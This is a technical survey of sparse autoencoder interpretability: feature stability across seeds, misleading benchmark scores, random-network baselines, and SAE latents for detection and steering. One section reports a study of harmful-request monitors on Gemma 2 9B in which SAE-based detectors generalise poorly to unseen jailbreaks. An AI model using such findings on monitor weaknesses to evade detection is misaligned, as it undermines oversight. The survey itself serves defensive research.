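They tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excludes it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections, and latents that were common in both were more likely to match. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched and usually almost none did.

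About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't replace every latent with narrower ones.

The comparison between texts is harder to interpret. A direction may have no match because its concept is missing from one text, because the direction moved as a result of the model being wrong, or only because of the seed. To isolate the effect of the text, we would have to subtract the disagreement between seeds on the same text.

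Latents can also match when the direction has moved. In the one-latent example, the best "dog" latent tilted by 16.8° or 40.3° depending on how many dogs were labradors. Those two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so they would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. To apply the criterion properly, an analyst would need to measure how far matched columns rotate when the text changes and compare that with how far they rotate between seeds.

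Training text also affects how well seeds agree. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable when their training text is unlike what the language model has learned, so they trained SAEs on text that the model itself generated. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of their latents on generated text, compared with 13% to 22% on collections of instructions. Generated text had no such advantage over web text. In each of five other models, one of the two web collections gave higher agreement. An analyst therefore cannot assume that an agreement rate found with one kind of training text holds for another. Using an SAE on text unlike its training text without retraining adds another risk, as Dorrell's violations on French and computer code showed.

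### Why agreement does not establish truth

Training runs can agree on wrong directions if the loss is lowest there, as it is for the tilted "dog" latent and the merged dictionary. In real networks, some choices that raise agreement also make such errors more likely. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more across seeds. In an extreme case, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five runs of an SAE with only 15 latents matched on 93.3% of them. But Chanin and colleagues measured the most feature hedging in small dictionaries.

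An L1 penalty raises a similar problem. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. The ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, and the TopK SAE explained 89%. The runs may agree more because the penalty can break ties between codes that TopK leaves unresolved, but the penalty also shrinks the codes and rewards absorption. This advantage in stability may not be general, since Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found TopK more consistent.

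Lim and colleagues found that latents were more likely to recur if their columns lay close to other columns in the same dictionary. Of six statistics from one training run, this crowding was the best single predictor of stability. Together, the six ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be easier to find again, and suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts.

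Absorption could produce the same pattern. Suppose the latents for labradors, poodles and beagles have each absorbed "dog", so that each column is an equal mix of "dog" and a direction specific to the breed. Any two of these columns then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the breed directions are perpendicular. These crowded columns would recur because absorption lowers the loss in every run. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

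### Making dictionaries more stable

Archetypal SAEs show that a training method can make runs agree without any evidence from the data. They require each dictionary column to stay close to a weighted average of fixed points, usually the centres of clusters found in the activations. Their developers reported that this constraint made dictionaries more stable. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run in these comparisons used the same cluster centres as its initial columns, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

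They compared three kinds of SAE on DINOv2 and Pythia-160M to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched columns in two runs, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

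An ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed more closely than the archetypal SAE, so the stability did not come from the constraint. When archetypal SAEs on Pythia started from different columns, their average distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. These tests used default settings, one layer of one language model and images of a single class, so the constraint might help in other settings.

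Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking the distance between runs throughout training. If runs start far apart and converge, the data and the loss must be causing the convergence. This is better evidence than agreement at the end alone, although the runs could still be converging on the wrong directions.

*Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, proposes another remedy, which is to require the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and its dictionary column to equal 1. This constraint leaves training fewer ways to reach different solutions. It made the features learned from different seeds more similar for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

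Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the dictionary columns from several runs and removed near-duplicates. They kept the 16,384 columns that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. With further training, some latents drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

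Pooling can remove features that arise by chance in a single run, but it keeps any error that most runs share. It may also discard rare concepts that only a few runs find. The pooled dictionary is the better choice when a result needs to replicate, but an analyst searching for rare concepts may do better to keep the latents that appeared only once and test them against labelled examples.

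## Can the standard scores tell real features from artifacts?

Researchers seldom retrain an SAE many times before interpreting it. They usually report scores for how well it reconstructs activations, how accurately a language model can describe its latents, and how well those latents detect or change a concept. A score is evidence of real features only if an SAE without them scores clearly lower. In recent experiments, some SAEs that had random parts or were trained on random networks scored nearly as well as ordinary ones.

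### What the scores measure

Explained variance compares the reconstruction with a constant guess:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}.$$

It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than the average activation.

To compute an automated explanation score, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires and describes the latent. A model then uses the description to predict whether the latent fires on other texts. If half of those texts activate the latent, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The inactive texts are usually chosen at random, which makes the test easy to pass. In the absorption example, a latent fired on texts about every kind of dog except labradors. The description "dogs" would be wrong only for texts about labradors, and a random sample may contain none.

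Sparse probing starts with a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The experimenter finds the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a probe on those latents alone. The probe never uses the dictionary, so shuffling the dictionary's columns would not change the score.

Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. In the RAVEL test, the experimenter copies the values of some latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", and training selects which latents to copy. The score averages two results: whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and whether it still gives French as the language of Paris. An edit that changed nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, so it would score about 0.5.

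The SAEBench suite combines these scores with others, including the absorption rate. Karvonen and colleagues used it on more than 200 SAEs and found that better scores on the usual proxies, such as reconstruction, did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, separated concepts better than other types despite slightly worse reconstruction.

### How much of a score is noise?

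Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. The spread in those scores shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single comparison is reliable at the 95% level.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
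| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one concept damages the probe for that concept more than the probes for other concepts. A related score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It measures how much the classifier improves when the experimenter switches off the latents for the unwanted concept.

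Both scores are noisy and, worse, can move in the wrong direction. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. On synthetic data, the spurious correlation removal score with many latents switched off was also negatively correlated with recovery of the true features. Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs.

The remaining scores can separate very different SAEs but often fail to separate similar ones. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, and could confidently distinguish the differences between variants from chance on only seven of 34 measures. Four of the seven measured reconstruction.

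### What a specification test has that a score lacks

Statisticians check whether a model is wrong with specification tests, which rely on a quantity whose behaviour is known when the model is right. For example, the two matrices in the sandwich formula are equal when a likelihood model is correct, so White proposed testing whether their estimates differ by more than sampling error would produce.

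An explained variance of 0.85 has no such reference value. Nobody can derive the score an SAE would get if its latents corresponded to nothing the network had learned, but experimenters can measure it by building a null model that they know lacks the structure of interest and running the whole analysis on it.

White's test tests the null hypothesis that the model is correct, while a comparison with a random baseline tests the null hypothesis that no features were learned. An SAE that beats the baseline has therefore found something, but its statistical model may still be wrong.

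### Good reconstruction with few true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with synthetic data. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary column.

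This test is hard because, by the rough formula for restricted isometry, 20 active features out of 3,200 require about 101 dimensions, slightly more than the data had. TopK's result shows that recovery was still possible.

In a second version, the probability of a feature ranged from about three in a million to 6%. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. Explained variance therefore did not distinguish TopK from the others. The most common 8% of features account for just over half of all feature occurrences in this data, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much while missing most of the dictionary.

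Recovery rates depend on a similarity threshold, and Tajfar and Tajfar showed how easily features cross such a threshold from one seed to another. But TopK also scored highest on a measure without a threshold, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest column. On SynthSAEBench data with 20 active latents, this average was 0.64 for TopK and at most 0.44 for the others.

### SAEs with random parts

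For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE could learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary columns stay at random directions, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. The firing thresholds and the dictionary still learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

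These baselines and the ordinary SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
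| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.87 for automated explanation, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAEs. However, no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder.

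Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. Some of the apparent ties may reflect noise. In the table, the trained SAE leads the frozen decoder by only 1.7 standard errors for one-latent probing, but by 3.1 for five-latent probing.

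Still, the gaps are small for scores that researchers have used as evidence of learned features. How to interpret them depends on which part of the SAE was random.

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Explanation and probing scores depend only on that firing, so the frozen-decoder baseline can score well with a meaningless dictionary. Its success shows that these scores are weak evidence about the dictionary's directions, but the firing patterns may still be meaningful.

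The frozen encoder tests the firing patterns. It did worse on explanations, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. In one-latent probing, it kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the dictionary's size, because some of the tens of thousands of random latents will match a concept by chance. A single good detector picked from so many latents is therefore weak evidence that training found the concept.

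The soft-frozen decoder can learn a lot about the features, even though its columns can't align closely with them. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within reach of any column is below $10^{-315}$. But a column can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with a perpendicular feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and 0.6 is far above the chance level of about 0.02. The baseline's success therefore mainly shows that high scores don't require precise directions.

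A stricter limit gives stronger evidence. If each column must have a similarity of at least 0.95 with its random direction, its similarity with a feature perpendicular to that direction can be at most about 0.31. An analyst who steered with such a column would add about three times as much of the random direction as of the feature. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, but one-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

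Editing scores varied little in the other settings. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to the score of an edit that does nothing. One frozen JumpReLU SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

### SAEs trained on random networks

An experimenter can also randomise the network instead of the SAE that explains it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used the weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.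 The third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

They also ran a control that should fail, feeding the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding so that a token no longer had a consistent representation.

For the largest model, explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar between the trained and random versions. For the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower explanation scores than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. The problem may therefore be worst for large models, where analysts most need reliable scores.

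Heap and colleagues offer a reply on behalf of SAEs, which is that the latents may describe something real that the random network inherited from its input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum $x = Df + \varepsilon$, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. Then

$$Wx = (WD)f + W\varepsilon,$$

which is again a sparse sum of the same features, with new directions. Language is full of sparse structure, since any given word is absent from most positions. An SAE could recover this structure correctly from a network that has learned nothing. In small experiments, random layers with nonlinearities even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

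On this view, the explanation scores are accurate, but they don't measure what training added, which is what the analyst wants to know. For example, a latent that fires on the word "bank" has a correct description in both networks.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from random ones with one simple measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while latents in random models generally kept responding to one or a few tokens. The stability of latents across seeds may also be useful, because it dropped sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights.

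### Suspected artifacts that turned out to be real

Scores and expectations can also lead researchers to reject real structure. For example, dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are hard to describe, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of all its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as usual.

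Dense latents therefore come from particular directions in the activations. This does not show that the model uses those directions, so Sun and colleagues also examined what the latents do. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. At layer 25, others raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that start with a certain letter.

The best causal evidence comes from removing the direction of a latent linked to the model's uncertainty about the next token. This changed the uncertainty far more than removing the directions of random latents did. The effect shrank when the experimenters held the rescaling of activations fixed, which suggests that the direction affects uncertainty through that rescaling.

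Another group of dense latents seems to change meaning with the text. Two opposed latents at layer 12 tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare and a press conference in another. For the pairs that worked best, steering in a given document moved the model's text towards the topic the latent had tracked there. When a judge compared the steered text with examples from the same document, it found at most about 5% of cases unclear, but 53% to 80% were unclear when the examples came from other documents. A latent like this would probably get a poor automated explanation score because no single description fits it, even though it affects what the model writes.

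Dense latents can reflect something real and still be misleading as a list of features, because Dorrell showed that the SAE's sign constraint can split one variable into a pair of opposed latents. Each latent in the pair covers one side of the variable, which fits the finding that no dense latent fires more than half the time.

Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they warn that dense latents may span the right space without aligning with the variables the model uses.

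### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against null models.

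The paper proposes a test that works with any score. The analyst computes the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. Getting a p-value that low requires at least 19 random networks. That is easy for a probe but takes a lot of compute for a large SAE, which must be retrained for each network.

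The choice of null changed the result in experiments with probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies, since much of the information is already in the token embeddings.

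A third experiment measured how much of the variation in places' latitude and longitude a probe could predict from Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone let it predict about 45%, all of which would have been attributed to the trained layers if the baseline had been guessing. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher. The difference was statistically clear by the end of the network, which supports the claim that the trained layers carry spatial information beyond what random layers preserve.

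A null model is useful only if it removes the structure in question. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but this would not help with an SAE retrained on the rotated data, because rotating the original encoder and dictionary in the same way leaves the loss and every latent's activations unchanged.

Comparison with random networks cannot show which of several explanations is right. In the paper's smallest example, two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Switching off either one leaves the behaviour unchanged, so each looks like a complete explanation. To discover that both matter, the analyst has to force one component on while the input is off. For the same reason, finding that a latent is sufficient for a behaviour does not show that the network relies on it alone.

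### Controls for a feature claim

The appropriate control depends on what an analyst claims about a latent.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The latent's direction is informative | An SAE with a frozen decoder should do clearly worse on a score that uses the dictionary |
| Its firing pattern is more than a lucky match | The best latent from an SAE with a frozen encoder should do clearly worse |
| The network learned the concept in training | An SAE trained on a random network, with the trained embeddings kept, should not contain an equally good latent |
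| The score measures recovery of features | On synthetic data, the score should rise with recovery and rank the true dictionary above a shuffled one |
| The difference is not noise | The result should hold across training seeds and repeated scoring |
| The network uses the concept | Interventions should have the predicted effect, and should rule out other explanations of the behaviour |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as any new type of SAE and reporting the gap for each score separately. Separate reporting is better than a single pass or fail because a baseline can match the trained SAE on one score and do much worse on another.

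These controls can catch latents that reflect chance, the text or the size of the dictionary, but they are much less likely to catch errors that lower the training loss. The merged "dog" and "labrador" latents would score higher than a random dictionary, reappear with other seeds and respond to concepts that the network had learned. Switching off the "labrador" latent could also affect how the network handles dogs in general, as switching off the latent for "short" affected spelling in Gemma. An analyst would have to test the "dog" latent on labelled labradors to find the error.

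## Which safety uses can be checked without assuming the features are real?

Many safety uses of SAEs depend only on claims about outcomes, which we can measure directly, whatever the dictionary converged to. These uses include detecting a concept, steering a model and looking for hypotheses about why a model misbehaves. For example, an analyst who only wants to flag texts about dogs can use labelled texts to measure how often the "dog" latent is right, whether or not it is a true feature.

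### What an outcome test needs

Suppose an analyst has settled on a detector. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the detector is right about text $x$ and 0 if it is wrong. Its accuracy on $n$ labelled texts is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i).$$

The fraction of texts that the detector classifies correctly is a sample average, so it converges to the detector's accuracy on the population the texts came from. The misspecified Poisson model estimated the mean correctly for the same reason. If the detector is right on 95 of 100 texts, a 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%, and the calculation does not involve the dictionary.

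The analyst must test the detector on texts that were not used to choose it. If 16,384 latents each fire at random on half of all texts, and the analyst tries them all on 20 labelled texts, about three will be right on at least 18 by luck. On new texts, those three will be right only half the time. An analyst who chooses a threshold, a steering strength or a training seed also needs fresh data for the final test.

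For a test result to hold in deployment, the deployment data also has to resemble the test data. In the merged dictionary, the "dog" latent fires for every dog except labradors. If a quarter of the dogs in the test are labradors, the latent fires for 75% of the dogs. If three-quarters of the dogs in deployment are labradors, it fires for only 25%.

A change in the concept's frequency can matter just as much. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

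### Detecting a concept

An analyst needs labelled examples to test a latent as a detector, and could use the same examples to train an ordinary probe on the activations. The SAE is therefore worth using only if it has some advantage over the probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for such an advantage on 113 labelled datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five kinds of ordinary classifier, then added classifiers trained on SAE latents (SAE probes) to the options and chose again. An SAE probe was the best option on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC on the test data.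 SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when there were few training examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the highest value, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But when they also gave ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe a pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

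In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to a real safety monitor, trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The roughly 4,000 training examples included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from training and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a harmful prompt.

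An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this final test. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. A group of about 20 latents fit them and did well on held-out examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on new ones, so the reconstruction error must have contained information that the probe needed for the new examples. An analyst who tested only on familiar examples would have concluded that the SAE lost almost nothing relevant.

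The researchers could not tell why the SAE did worse. The network may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAE learned badly. The answer matters to someone trying to understand the network, but a developer who needs a monitor can choose the linear probe without knowing it.

### New languages, datasets and combinations

A latent that detects a concept well in one kind of text can fail in another. One latent studied by Kantamneni and colleagues detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, and its automatically written description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this limitation.

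In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept, whether a model can answer a question from the information it is given. They chose latents and trained probes on SQuAD, a dataset of passages with answerable and unanswerable questions. On held-out SQuAD questions, the best latents in layer 31 of Gemma 2 classified about 80% correctly and the probes about 90%.

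*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* then tested the SAE latents and the probe on other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, some of which contained unknown variables. A few latents matched the probe on another set of questions about passages. Latents did badly on yes/no questions. Some did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. According to the paper's conference abstract, latents ranged from almost random to better than probes on unfamiliar datasets.

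At layer 20, other latents did detect answerability in the celebrity and yes/no questions, but the researchers could not have found them with SQuAD alone. Combining several latents improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. An analyst therefore needs labelled examples from each kind of text the detector will be used on.

Features that each appeared in the training texts can also appear together for the first time in a new text. Suppose three features have directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each has strength 1 when active. Each training text contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and we want a probe for feature 1.

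| Active features | Score along $d_1 - d_3$ | Score along $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 (training) | −1.5 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | 0 | 0.5 |

The direction $d_1 - d_3$ separates the training texts by the widest margin, so a probe will probably learn it. That probe correctly classifies any held-out text with the familiar pairs. On the new pair, its score lies exactly halfway between the two training scores, so it does no better than chance. A probe along the true direction $d_1$ would be right in all three cases, but the training texts give no reason to prefer it. Real features would be useful here because they could justify trusting a detector on untested combinations.

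Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that both linear probes and SAE encoders have this weakness, because they learn from the combinations in their training data. An iterative search for the codes does not depend on those combinations. With a dictionary learned from real activations, this search beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tested with Gemma-2-2B. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method that beat probes trained directly on the activations.

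### Steering against a random direction

To test steering, an analyst changes the activations and measures the effect on the model's output. Almost any large change affects the output, so the test should also try changes of equal size in random directions. It should also try a simple alternative such as difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average activation with it.

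*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports both comparisons for AION-1, a model trained on astronomical surveys. The model's inputs include images of galaxies and a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels without changing the image changed the model's brightness estimate by 79% for a typical galaxy. Kendiukhov then tried to restore the estimate by adding a vector to the activations halfway through the model's encoder.

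He trained 15 BatchTopK SAEs with different sizes, sparsity levels and seeds. For each one, he built the steering vector from the latents that fired most selectively when the map was correct. All the vectors had the same length.

| Source of the steering vector | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
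| Principal component analysis | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Every SAE beat the random direction, so the dictionaries contained useful information about the map. But 13 of the 15 did worse than difference in means, which needs no SAE. Three SAEs that differed only in their random seed recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, so a study with one seed could have reached a favourable or an unfavourable conclusion.

Reconstruction quality did not identify the SAEs that steered well. The SAE with the best reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5% of the drop. The SAE that steered best left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its latents ever fired. An analyst would have to choose an SAE by its steering results and then repeat the test on new galaxies, because the best of 15 results is probably partly luck.

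The random direction also became more effective as the interventions grew, and eventually recovered 48% of the drop. Someone who tested only the SAE vectors at that strength could have mistaken a general effect of large interventions for control over the concept.

### Steering language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) is the largest comparison for language models. It took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and used a language model to write examples of each. A second model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. For each concept, *AxBench* used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to compute the score.

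| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. The scores are averages over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B.

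Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from inaccurate descriptions, since choosing latents with labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection task may also be fairly easy, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

The better detectors were not better at steering. Latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered worse than either group of latents. An analyst who wants to use a latent for both detection and steering therefore has to test it separately for each.

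Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Some latents respond to a word in the input, while others make the model more likely to produce certain words, and few do both. One latent in an early layer fired strongly on "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat the word "school". Strengthening a latent in a later layer made the model write naturally about hair, although the texts that activated it had no apparent connection to hair.

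They gave each latent an output score, which measures how much strengthening it on a neutral prompt raises the probability of the words its dictionary column points towards. Keeping only latents that scored at least 0.1 raised the AxBench result for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs at these layers, so a large part of the improvement came before the filter was applied. The filter also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other methods' results cover all 500 concepts. The reply shows that an analyst can predict which latents will steer well, but not that SAEs can steer towards any given concept.

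Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. For several forums, the latents steered about as well as fine-tuning had in AxBench. Prompting still worked better, but it also scored higher than it had in AxBench, so the new concepts may have been easier. Removing the filter for causal effect made only a modest difference, although Jørgensen and Hansen had expected it to matter a lot.

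Prompting is thus the better choice if a developer only wants a model to write about something. But it does not test whether a concept inside the model causes a behaviour, and it may not help with a model that resists instructions. Steering can still be useful in those cases, as long as the analyst measures its effect.

### Why firing does not determine the effect

An analyst cannot work out a latent's effect from when it fires, because two networks can have the same activations and outputs on every text but respond differently when an activation is changed. Suppose both networks' activations always have the form $(a, 0)$. The first network outputs $a$, and the second outputs $a + 5b$, where $b$ is the second coordinate. Their outputs match on every text because $b$ is always zero. Adding the vector $(0, 1)$ to the activation does not change the first network's output but raises the second's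 by 5.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If an intervention moves activations in a direction they do not naturally vary in, observations alone place no limit on its effect. In the paper's tests, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the range of the observed activations. However, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so its activations could differ in at most ten dimensions. With more prompts per group, less of the vector would lie outside that range.

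An analyst with access to the network's weights can do better by computing gradients. Let $F(x)$ be the output and $\Delta(x)$ the change that the intervention makes to activation $x$. For small changes, the average effect is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^\top \nabla F(x)\big],$$

which requires one backward pass through the network for each prompt.

Guo and colleagues switched off latents in four combinations of model and SAE. When this had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change when a latent fired only on earlier tokens. This is probably why it did worse than chance.

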